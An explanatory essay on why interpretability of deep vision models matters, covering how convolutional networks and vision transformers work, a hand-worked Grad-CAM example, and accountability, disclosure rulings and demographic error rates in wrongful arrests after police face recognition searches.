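# Why interpretability of deep vision models matters: accountability, regulation, debugging and neuroscience

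## What makes a vision model a black box, and what would opening it show?

A deep vision model is a neural network that takes an image and returns a prediction about it, such as an object's name, a face's identity or the probability that a scan shows a tumour. Developers have built such models into diagnostic software, vehicles and surveillance systems. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on large vision models, traces their rise to 2012, when a deep network won the ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into categories. Older methods relied on visual features that engineers designed by hand, but the winning network learned its features from raw pixels, so nobody had chosen them or had a list of them.

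Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns an input into an output. Lawyers and regulators want it for accountability, which means that someone must answer for a system's behaviour and can face consequences for it. Developers want it so they can find and repair faults. Neuroscientists want it so they can compare the brain with an artificial system that recognises objects. These groups may need different kinds of understanding, and perhaps none of them needs a full understanding of the model.

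### From pixels to a label

A network receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) write the computation that turns these numbers into a label as $\hat{y} = g(f(x))$, where $x$ is the image, $f$ is a long feature extractor and $g$ is a short classifier at the end. They note that most interpretability research concentrates on $g$ and on the features that reach it. Work on $f$ itself is at an early stage and mostly concerns its top layers.

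In a convolutional network, $f$ consists of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, say 3 × 3, that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, adds up the products and sets any negative total to zero. The results form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Each layer has many filters and so produces many maps, and the next layer runs its own filters over those maps. Pooling layers shrink the maps, so a filter late in the network covers a large part of the original image. Early filters tend to respond to edges, and later ones to more complex patterns built from those edges. A feature is any visual pattern that some part of the network responds to, such as a curve or a dog's snout.

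These stacks can be very deep. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained networks of up to 152 layers on ImageNet and tried about 1,000 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. They made networks this deep trainable by adding each block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction to its input. After the last block, the network averages each feature map to a single number. The classifier then takes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities.

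The vision transformer does without convolution. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches and treated them as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224-pixel image yields 196. The network turns each patch into a vector and computes three further vectors from it, a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, these enter the attention operation:

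$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{p'}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^\top$ scores every patch against every other patch, and scaling by a factor based on $p'$, the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a sensible range. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one. Each patch then receives a weighted average of all the values. Attention can therefore connect the top-left corner of an image with the bottom-right in a single layer, which a 3 × 3 filter cannot do. This makes the computation harder to follow, because after a few layers the vector at one patch's position may carry information from anywhere in the picture.

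### Why the weights do not give the reason

The developer supplies labelled images, and the training program repeatedly measures the model's error on them and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces it. Nobody specifies what a given filter should detect. ResNet-50, a widely used residual network, has about 25 million parameters by Fel's count, and ViT-H, a large vision transformer, has 632 million. Reading them at one second each would take 289 days for ResNet-50 and twenty years for ViT-H, and the reader still wouldn't know the reasons for either model's decisions.

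Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, think "black box" is not quite the right term for a neural network. Researchers know exactly which mathematical operations the network performs, and they can look up any parameter. But they can't connect its millions of values to the concepts people care about, such as the reason the model mistook a cat for a dog. Rudner and Toner contrast this with a linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. If that model multiplies years of schooling by 2,500, anyone can see that another year adds 2,500 to the prediction.

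Rudner and Toner treat the variable with the larger parameter as more important, but even in that simple case this holds only if the two variables range over similar values. Lipton adds in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, first released in 2016, that such weights also depend on which inputs the model includes. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system. Still, the variables have names, so people can at least begin to argue about them.

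Images offer no such starting point because a pixel, unlike an employee's age, has no fixed meaning. The pixel in row 40, column 112 may be sky in one photograph and fur in the next. Shifting a dog ten pixels to the left changes many of the inputs but not the right answer. Even a linear classifier on raw pixels would therefore be hard to interpret. Lipton considers it an advantage of deep networks that they work on raw or lightly processed inputs, which people find meaningful, but this is true of whole images and hardly of single pixels. An explanation of a credit decision can begin with income and debts, whereas an explanation of a vision model must first find the units (regions, patterns, named concepts) in which to state a reason.

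### Opacity, interpretability and transparency

This difficulty is only one way for a system to be opaque. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three. The first is secrecy, when a company keeps its system confidential to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code, let alone a network. The third comes from the computation itself, which works in very many dimensions at once and need not follow steps that people would recognise. One of her examples, a small network for reading handwritten digits, did not divide the task into finding a bar, a loop or a diagonal stroke, as a person describing it might.

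These three problems have different remedies. A court can end the secrecy by ordering a vendor of face recognition software to hand over its weights. A defendant who lacks the technical knowledge to analyze them can hire an expert. But the expert still faces the third problem, understanding how the weights produce the model's output, and a court order can't solve that. Interpretability research addresses only this last problem.

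Transparency, as regulators commonly use the word, is broader than interpretability and in some ways easier to achieve. It covers disclosing what data a developer trained a system on, how often the system makes errors and on which people, what its documentation contains, and where it is in use. A developer can publish all of this about a model that nobody understands, and a laboratory may understand a model rather well without publishing anything.

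Lipton uses "transparency" differently, to mean an understanding of the mechanism, so it is a form of interpretability in the sense given above. He divides it into simulatability (a person could work through the whole computation in reasonable time), decomposability (each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning) and algorithmic transparency (the training procedure has known properties, such as reaching a unique solution). Deep networks do badly on all three. Lipton points out that people do too, although they still give reasons for what they do.

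Lipton contrasts this understanding of mechanism with post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why a model or a decision came out as it did, and a post hoc one may be useful without showing how the model works. It is convenient because the developer can add it without replacing an accurate model. However, it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Lipton describes a system in which one network chose actions and a second, trained on reasons that human players had given, produced verbal reasons for them. The second network's reasons could sound sensible but have little to do with the first network's choices.

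Some authors reserve "explainability" for post hoc methods and "interpretability" for models that people can understand directly, but according to Wan and colleagues, most use the words interchangeably.

### Ways of looking inside

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is a heatmap that scores how much each part of an image counted towards one output. Fel defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model and an input and returns one number for each input variable. Some methods use the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others cover part of the image and record how far the score drops. Either way, the map applies only to one image, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

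A concept vector is a direction in the network's internal activations that stands for an idea people can name. One layer's activations for an image form a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. To find the vector for "striped", a researcher runs striped images and random images through the network and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped images. The researcher can then shift the activations of a zebra photograph slightly in that direction and see whether the zebra score rises. This tests the effect of a concept, whereas a heatmap only marks a place in the image, but someone has to choose the concept first. Later methods, including one of Fel's, extract candidate concepts from the activations without a predefined list.

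Feature visualisation shows what activates a part of the network in general, rather than in a particular photograph. The researcher starts from noise or an arbitrary picture and changes the pixels step by step to activate the chosen part as strongly as possible. Lipton describes a case in which dog faces appeared all over the image, probably because the training set contained many animals. In the series that Rudner and Toner reproduce, early layers produce lines, middle layers textures, and late layers something like objects. They add that such pictures do not help an operator judge whether the system is accurate, fair or reliable.

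A single unit in a vision model often responds to several unrelated things, which complicates all work on single units. A sparse autoencoder addresses this problem. It is a second network, trained to approximate the model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. If $a$ is the activation vector for an image, the autoencoder approximates it as $a \approx \sum_k z_k d_k$, where each $d_k$ is a direction from the dictionary and training pushes nearly all the coefficients $z_k$ to zero. The researcher looks at the images that give a particular $z_k$ its highest values and tries to name what they share. These names are human interpretations of directions learned from the model's activations, and any part of $a$ that the sum fails to reconstruct stays unexplained.

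The remaining approach is to build a model that is interpretable by design, so that a person can follow the computation itself. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, first scores an image of a bird for named properties such as wing colour and beak shape, then computes the species from those scores alone, so anyone can check which properties led to the answer. But the scores usually come from an ordinary deep network, so only the step from scores to species is readable. Whether such models should replace opaque ones where the stakes are high is a separate debate.

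### A heatmap worked by hand

Grad-CAM is an attribution method simple enough to compute on paper. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, apply it to the last convolutional layer, on the reasoning that features there are already fairly abstract but still have a position in the image. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of that layer and $y^c$ the score for class $c$ before softmax. The method first gives each map a weight, the average of the gradient over all $Z$ positions in the map:

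$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Take an invented network with only two feature maps, each 2 × 2, and a photograph with a cat on the left and a dog at the lower right. The first map responds to striped fur and the second to a dog's snout:

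$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the class "tiger cat", let the gradients be

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^2} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & -0.6 \\ -0.4 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first set adds up to 2 and the second to −2. Division by four gives $\alpha_1 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_2 = -0.5$: more striped fur would raise the score, and more snout would lower it. The weighted sum and the heatmap are then

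$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.5\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & -1.5 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Software stretches this grid to the size of the photograph and colours it, which highlights the cat on the left. Real networks have only a slightly finer grid. For VGG, a standard network of the time, it is 14 × 14, so each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image.

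If the first map responded to pointed ears instead of striped fur, or to a photographer's watermark that happened to lie across the cat, every number above would stay the same, and so would the heatmap. The heatmap shows where the evidence was, but not what it was. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that in their own example, the coarse map shows where the cat is but not why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They multiply the map by a sharper, pixel-level gradient picture, which brings out stripes, ears and eyes, but a viewer must still guess which of these mattered.

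The arithmetic also loses the evidence against "tiger cat". The lower-right cell scored −1.5 and the upper-right cell −0.5, but both appear as zero. Selvaraju and colleagues offer a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients. It would give these cells 1.5 and 0.5, marking them as regions whose removal would make the network more confident of a cat. The averaging step also loses detail, since it treats the gradient as 0.5 everywhere in the first map, although it ranged from 0.2 to 0.8.

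A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a network's output, but not which feature of that part mattered. How serious this limitation is depends on the fault. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task. Lipton imagines a data set in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier could learn to call everything orange a basketball, and it would score well even on new images from the same source. A heatmap would cover the ball whether the network relied on its colour or its shape, so it would not reveal the shortcut. If the shortcut were a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray, a heatmap would have a fair chance of exposing it, because the mark lies away from the lungs.

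A heatmap might also fail in a worse way, by marking places that the network did not rely on. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, whether or not it looks plausible. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that a completely faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model. Nobody could read that, so any explanation a person can use leaves something out. What it includes should still be accurate, and researchers have devised tests to catch explanations that are wrong. A viewer cannot check a heatmap's accuracy just by looking at it, because she can only compare it with what she would have found relevant herself.

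### What researchers want from an explanation

Fel regards finding a single definition of explainability as a Sisyphean task, so he looks at what people want it for. He names six aims: to build trust in predictions, understand what a model has learned, meet regulatory requirements and obtain certification, uncover bias, anticipate failures, and debug. In his visual examples, a clinician sees which region of a scan influenced a diagnosis, and engineers at SNCF, the French national railway, check that an autonomous train's system recognises stop signs. His examples for regulation and bias, however, are credit scoring and recruitment, where the variables already have names. The step from tables to images is hardest in these areas, because a rejected applicant can dispute an entry for her debts but not a pixel.

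These aims require different kinds of explanation. A developer who debugs with an unfaithful heatmap will repair the wrong thing but may notice the mistake. A certifier needs evidence about all the images a model will meet, and an attribution map covers only one. Wan and colleagues draw this distinction between local explanations, of a single result, and global ones, of the model's complete decision logic. Trust is the most problematic aim. Lipton argues that if trust means confidence that the model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. If trust means a feeling of ease, a plausible but false explanation may produce it as well as a true one. Trust makes more sense as an aim when conditions in use differ from those in testing, and when the user wants to know which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many.

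Interpretability also has a scientific aim. In his thesis, Fel treats deciphering a new kind of intelligence as a motive in its own right. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that people could learn how to do a task from a model that is much better at it than they are. Lipton more modestly suggests that scientists could treat the patterns a model has learned as hypotheses to test by other means. Artificial networks appeal to vision researchers partly because they can record every unit, on any image, as often as they like, and switch units off to see what changes, which no experiment on a living brain allows.

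## What must be known to hold someone to account for a vision system's mistake?

Some of the best-documented cases of a vision model's mistake harming a particular person come from police face recognition. In the United States, Angela Lipps, Robert Dillon and Alain Vizcay Osorio each went to jail after software linked their photograph to someone else's crime, and each has sued. None of the suits has reached a verdict, and much of what follows about the officers' conduct is still allegation.

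### Three arrests and the facts that were missing

Officers in Tennessee arrested Lipps in July 2025 for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, where she says she had never been. She spent nearly six months in custody, until her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Gulf News reported in *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* that part of her detention also concerned probation violations in an unrelated matter. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo had taken the photo from a fake identity card the thief used and run it through Clearview AI's software, which returned Lipps's social media picture as a lead. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the bank's surveillance images. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail* quotes their chief at the time,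 who pointed out that the photo on a fake card might not show the person carrying it.

Lipps sued Fargo and its detective Lucas Heck in September 2026. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she alleges that Heck sought a warrant without corroborating the lead, that a West Fargo investigator with the same lead declined to seek one, and that she does not look like the woman in the footage. Fargo and Heck deny that they broke the law or relied on the software alone. But the city acknowledges that its police had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training, as Biometric Update reported in *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. No court has yet decided between these accounts.

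In November 2023 a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. An officer photographed the restaurant's security screen with his phone, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a facial recognition search with those pictures. The police report described Dillon, a commercial crabber who lives more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, as a 93 per cent match. Deputies arrested him in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after his lawyer showed that he had been at work, as Reason recounts in *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026).

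Dillon's lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) allege in the *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the officer who applied for the warrant left out most of the evidence pointing away from him. They say that a licence-plate search had found no trace of his vehicles in the county, that the suspect was supposedly a regular at the restaurant, and that the witness who picked Dillon from a line-up had not seen the crime. The original version, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), also named the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs a face database that agencies across Florida use, but the amended version does not. The court has made no findings on the facts.

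A judge has ruled in Osorio's case, but only on whether the suit may proceed. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an Argentine legal news report, gives a full account. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspect cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software, which linked it to a mugshot of Osorio. Kilmer wrote in his signed complaint that he had found the mugshot with "investigative tools", compared it with the video and concluded that the two men matched. Officers arrested Osorio in January 2025, and he spent two weeks in custody. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after Osorio proved that he had been working in Nebraska.

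In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith held that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He compared unquestioning trust in the software to trust in a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, though he granted that the software is probably more reliable. He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Meredith made both rulings at a stage when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's facts are true, and he added that later evidence might still entitle Kilmer to immunity.

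Ordinary facts about where these people had been cleared them, and the police could have looked for those facts before arresting them. The judges who signed the warrants needed other facts. If the allegations are right, Osorio's judge did not know that software had picked Osorio out, and Dillon's judge did not know how poor the image was. Nobody in Fargo seems to have checked which picture West Fargo had searched. These facts all concern how people used the software, and an expert could have understood its whole network without learning any of them.

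In a later Jacksonville case, the software made a correct match, but police arrested the wrong man. A sex offender had sent an undercover officer two photographs copied from another man's Facebook page. The search found the man in the photographs, and the sheriff's office arrested him, as Biometric Update reported in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. Even a perfect explanation of the match would only have confirmed that he was the man pictured, without revealing that someone else had sent the photographs.

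It can even be unclear who made the mistake. Police in Minnesota held Kylese Perryman, then 19, for five days in 2021 over robberies he had not committed. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023), Perryman could not say in his complaint whether the analysts who ran the software or the detective who later compared the pictures had misidentified him. Accountability has to start with a record of who did what, which Perryman did not have.

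### How a face matcher arrives at a name

A face matcher uses the same kind of network as an image classifier, but it cannot have one output per person, because it must handle people who were not in its training data. It outputs an embedding instead, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates for the face. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), researchers at Google, used 128 numbers. They trained the network on triplets: a photograph $a$, another photograph $p$ of the same person, and a photograph $n$ of someone else. Training adjusts the weights until, as far as possible,

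$$\|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 + \alpha < \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2$$

where $f$ is the network and $\alpha$ a safety margin. In words, two photographs of one person should lie closer together than photographs of two people. Nobody tells the network to measure the distance between the eyes or the width of the nose. It may use whatever pattern in the pixels helps.

For a search, the police supply a probe image of the unknown person. The software computes its embedding and compares it with the stored embedding of every photograph in a database. A common measure is cosine similarity, which for vectors of length one is the sum of the products of their coordinates. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, that the probe came out as (0.6, 0.8), and that the database held three people:

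| Person | Embedding | Similarity to a sharp probe (0.6, 0.8) | Similarity to a blurred probe (0.28, 0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| C | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.28 |

With the sharp image, A ranks first with a score of 0.96. If blur shifts the probe's embedding to (0.28, 0.96), B ranks first, also with 0.96. The camera filmed the same person both times, so at least one of these matches is an innocent stranger, and the officer cannot tell which from the scores.

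An operator can set a threshold, say 0.9, and see only the candidates who score above it, or ask for the ten most similar faces however low their scores. Michael King, a biometrics expert, told the court in *State v. Tybear Miles* (New Jersey Supreme Court, 2026) that agencies may set the threshold low to make sure the list fills up. A search then always produces names, even when the culprit is not in the database.

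Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. The expected number above a threshold is the number of photographs, $N$, times the false match rate, the chance that two photographs of different people score above it. The Pinellas database held over 38.5 million images in 2022. With a hypothetical false match rate of one in a million, a search would return 38 or 39 photographs of the wrong people on average. If the culprit is in the database once and has a 95 per cent chance of scoring above the threshold, then a candidate picked at random from those above it is the culprit with a probability of $0.95/(38.5+0.95)$, or about 2 per cent. A higher score raises that probability by an amount that depends on the software, the image and the database. This is why the ACLU insists that a 93 per cent score does not mean a 93 per cent chance that the police have the right man.

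One possible explanation of such a match is a heatmap showing which parts of the probe raised the similarity score. For Dillon, the map might well have marked his eyes, nose and mouth, as it would for a correct match. The search picks the most similar faces out of millions, so a false match does resemble the suspect, and a faithful heatmap would show that real resemblance. It could still expose a cruder fault, such as a match that depends on a shadow or the edge of the picture.

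Named features would be easier to dispute than the coordinates of an embedding, which have no names to compare with a face. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) reports that Dillon told the police by telephone that he has a scar from his hairline to his nose. An officer can look for a scar in a photograph. The officer could also crop the probe differently or use another frame, and see whether the same candidate still ranks first. The most useful answer might be how often the candidate was the right person in past searches with images this poor and scores this high. Calculating that requires records of past cases but no knowledge of the network.

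The line-up that often follows a face search may not be an independent check. The software chose the candidate because he resembles the culprit, whereas the police choose the other photographs because they resemble the candidate. An honest witness will therefore tend to pick him. According to the ACLU, police used a line-up in more than half of the fifteen publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after a face search, and the witness chose the wrong person. In the case of Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles away, an 85 per cent match and a line-up were the only investigative techniques that Reason could identify in *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Jacksonville's sheriff denies that face recognition decided the matter.

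### What courts have ordered the police to disclose

A New Jersey court has given the most detailed judicial answer to what an accused person must know. In November 2019 a man robbed a shop in the state at gunpoint. A state intelligence centre searched for a match to a still from the security footage and found none. Detectives then sent the footage to the New York Police Department, where an analyst chose another still and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two witnesses picked his photograph from line-ups. His lawyers asked for thirteen items about the search, and the state supplied two.

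The trial judge refused to order disclosure of the other eleven items because, in her view, the software had only contributed a photograph to a line-up and the case rested on the witnesses. The New Jersey Appellate Division disagreed in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). It reasoned that if the police build a line-up around a mistaken match, the culprit is not there for the witness to choose. It ordered the state to hand over the items because Arteaga needed them to challenge the witnesses and the investigation and to show that someone else might be guilty. It did not exclude the witnesses' identifications from the trial.

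Tybear Miles, who is charged with murder over a 2021 shooting in Jersey City, asked for the same thirteen items. An informant had identified a man in street footage as "Fat Daddy" and given the police his Instagram account. The police then ran the profile picture through face recognition. In June 2026 the state's highest court rejected the thirteen items as a fixed checklist but upheld most of what they were meant to achieve. Under the ruling, the state must identify its tools and disclose how it used them.

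| Items that Arteaga's lawyers requested | Position of the New Jersey Supreme Court in Miles's case |
|---|---|
| 1. Software name, maker, version and year | Disclose |
| 2. Source code | Not yet; Miles must first show a particular need |
| 3. Facial measurements used, and their weights | Not on the court's list; if proprietary, the same test as for source code |
| 4. Error rates and how the maker calculated them | Disclose key performance figures, including public documents on error rates |
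| 5. Results in government tests | Disclose |
| 6–7. Original probe image, edited copies and list of edits | Disclose |
| 8. Matched photograph with its score or rank | State has supplied part |
| 9. Meaning and scale of the scores | Disclose |
| 10. Candidate list | State has supplied part |
| 11. Size, sources and upkeep of the database | Disclose information on the database, in general terms |
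| 12–13. Analyst's report, name and training | Disclose |

The source code and the list of measurements are the only items that concern the software's inner workings, and the only ones Miles has not obtained. The court did not rule out their disclosure. If the state shows good cause to protect a trade secret, the defendant must show a "particularized need". The judge then weighs how specific the request is, whether an expert supports it, and whether a protective order could protect the secret. Arteaga had a detailed statement from an expert, but Miles's lawyer admitted that he did not know whether the code would help Miles.

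The source code might not help Arteaga much. The judges in his case quoted an earlier opinion on DNA software, which describes source code as human-made instructions that may contain bugs. That description fits a program whose rules somebody wrote. In a deep face matcher, the code mostly specifies the layers and the order of the arithmetic, while the behaviour that matters depends on the learned weights, which the request does not mention. The request for a list of measurements suits a deep network even less. The court relied on a 2013 law review note for the idea that such software measures "nodal points", the peaks and valleys of a face, but a network with 128 unnamed coordinates has no such list to disclose. Arteaga's expert asked better questions, about the training data and the model's accuracy for particular groups of people.

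The simpler items were more informative. One search ranked Miles eighth of ten, behind other people, and a defence lawyer can make good use of that ranking without an expert. Another search returned five different pictures of him as its top five results. The New Jersey State Police had no record of a request in his case, and the public defender's office told the court that it was "very unclear" where the search results had come from.

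Disclosure can only begin if the accused learns that there was a face search. In January 2025, an Ohio judge threw out evidence against Qeyeon Tolbert, a murder suspect, because the detectives' warrant application had left out the face search and the other people it returned. Prosecutors appealed, as Biometric Update reported in *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. Fan (2025), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, discusses how pretrial notice and disclosure enable defendants to challenge such identifications, and how expert witnesses can teach juries how fallible the identifications are.

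### Unequal error rates and the duty to check for them

An accused person can examine one search, but finding out whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others requires testing it on many faces. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) made the question famous with *Gender Shades*, which tested three commercial products on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst product misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. But the products labelled faces as male or female rather than matching them to identities, and they date from 2018, so their error rates are a poor guide to the chance of a false match today.

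The main evidence on matching comes from a 2019 US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report on demographic effects, for which Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and in some algorithms by more than 100, while missed match rates varied far less. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms produced more false matches for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, and more for women than for men. Several algorithms from China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data plays a part. The most accurate algorithms tended to show smaller differences, and in some database searches the researchers detected no difference in false matches.

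A single threshold can produce such gaps without anyone intending them. If the network places the faces of one group closer together, more pairs of strangers from that group will score above 0.9. If their false match rate were ten in a million instead of the invented rate of one in a million, a search of the 38.5 million Pinellas images would list 385 strangers instead of 38 or 39.

NIST now tests algorithms continuously in its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, and its published results still show false match rates that differ between demographic groups, by much more in some products than in others. It therefore makes sense to assess a particular product and version at a particular threshold, rather than face recognition in general. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy for the state's police allows only algorithms that NIST has evaluated. It also requires a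 minimum accuracy for every demographic group, but leaves each agency to set the percentage. Even a good NIST result would not show that an algorithm is accurate on a phone photograph of a security screen, because most of the test images are of far better quality.

The Court of Appeal of England and Wales dealt with the duty to check in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). The police had used live face recognition in Cardiff to compare people in crowds with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whom the cameras had probably scanned, challenged the practice. The court found for him on several grounds, including that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras, and that the police's data protection assessment was deficient.

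The police had also failed in their duty under equality law to consider whether the system might discriminate. They had never tried to check, either directly or through independent tests, whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer would not reveal its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges thought this understandable, but said the police still had to meet their duty and could not delegate it. Officers reviewed each alert before acting on it, but the judges did not consider this sufficient, since people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

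The court did not find that the software was biased. There was no clear evidence either way, partly because the system deleted the data of people who triggered no alert, to protect their privacy, so nobody could calculate error rates by group from its use on the street. Bridges won because the police had a duty to find out whether the software was biased and had not done so. They could have tested it on a suitable set of faces under controlled conditions, without understanding how the network works.

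### Do people have a moral claim to reasons?

The right to a fair trial and the rule against arrest without cause protect people in police stations and courtrooms. Some philosophers defend a broader moral right to an explanation, which would hold even where no statute grants one, though European law does grant a version. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) derives the moral right from what she calls informed self-advocacy. To look after their own interests under institutions that hold power over them, such as employers, welfare offices and courts, people must be able to plan around the rules beforehand and contest mistakes and unfair treatment afterwards. For this they need to know the rules and how officials applied them. She argues that the interest in self-advocacy is important enough to give institutions a duty to explain.

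This argument applies less well to face matching when it concerns planning than when it concerns contesting a decision. A loan applicant who learns that her debts counted against her can pay them off before she applies again. Nobody can plan around resembling a robber, and knowing the rules in advance would not have helped Dillon. He does have a very strong interest in contesting the result.

Drawing on legal practice, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that, because explanations take time and effort, societies tend to demand one only when a decision affects someone else, there is some reason to suspect an error, and knowing about the error would do some good, such as allowing compensation. A disputed arrest meets all three conditions. The explanation should then give the main factors in the decision, whether changing one of them would have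 changed the outcome, and why two similar cases ended differently. They think this doesn't require the source code, just as a person can explain a decision without a map of her neurons. For a face match, a useful answer might be that a frontal photograph would have moved the candidate from first place to fortieth.

London (2019) doubts that explanation is this important. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it works, and that it is still unclear how lithium affects mood. Trials showed that the drugs worked, and that was reason enough to use them. Theories about mechanisms have often misled medicine. If a system's accuracy is well established for a specific task, requiring explanations could lead hospitals to choose worse systems and harm patients.

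London's standard is strict for police searches because it requires evidence for the particular use, and nobody has pointed to a trial showing that a search with phone pictures of a grainy screen finds the right man. His view would therefore condemn the search that led to Dillon, even if suspects had no right to reasons. The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because a patient who takes a well-tested drug shares in its expected benefit, while a suspect gains very little from the accuracy of the search that picked him out. If he is innocent, a low error rate counts as evidence against him, and he needs a way to show that his own case is one of the errors. He would do that with the probe image, the candidate list and his time sheets, so this objection to London supports a right to the record of the case more than a right to an explanation of the network.

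Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold algorithms to a standard that no human decision-maker meets. A judge explains a ruling by citing reasons, not by describing the processes in her brain, of which she knows little. They would likewise ask machines only for reasons at the level of ordinary practical reasoning, not for an account of the underlying mechanism.

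The objection is especially strong for faces, because people recognise a face without being able to say how. One of the witnesses against Arteaga was "super sure", and no court would ask which features had made her so. Instead, as the New Jersey Appellate Division explains, judges look at how long the witness saw the culprit and in what conditions, how much time passed, who ran the line-up and what that officer told the witness. Arteaga requested close equivalents, namely the quality of the probe, the edits, the make-up of the database and the analyst's training, so on this comparison the court was treating software much as it already treats witnesses.

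There are still reasons to hold a face matcher to a stricter standard than a witness. A witness testifies in one case, whereas 221 agencies have access to the Pinellas database, so one flaw can recur across a whole state. Experts can also test a matcher on a million pairs of faces, which they couldn't do with a witness. A stricter standard seems fair where it is easy to meet and where mistakes repeat. That justifies requiring tests, but it gives less support to requiring an explanation of the mechanism, which is hard to produce and which nobody has shown to be useful in these cases.

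In *Explainability won't save AI* (2021), a Brookings Institution commentary, Jessica Newman worries that the emphasis on explanation distracts from governance. An organisation can display a heatmap without changing its procedures. She notes that, in practice, explanation techniques mostly help engineers debug their own models and do little for the people those models affect.

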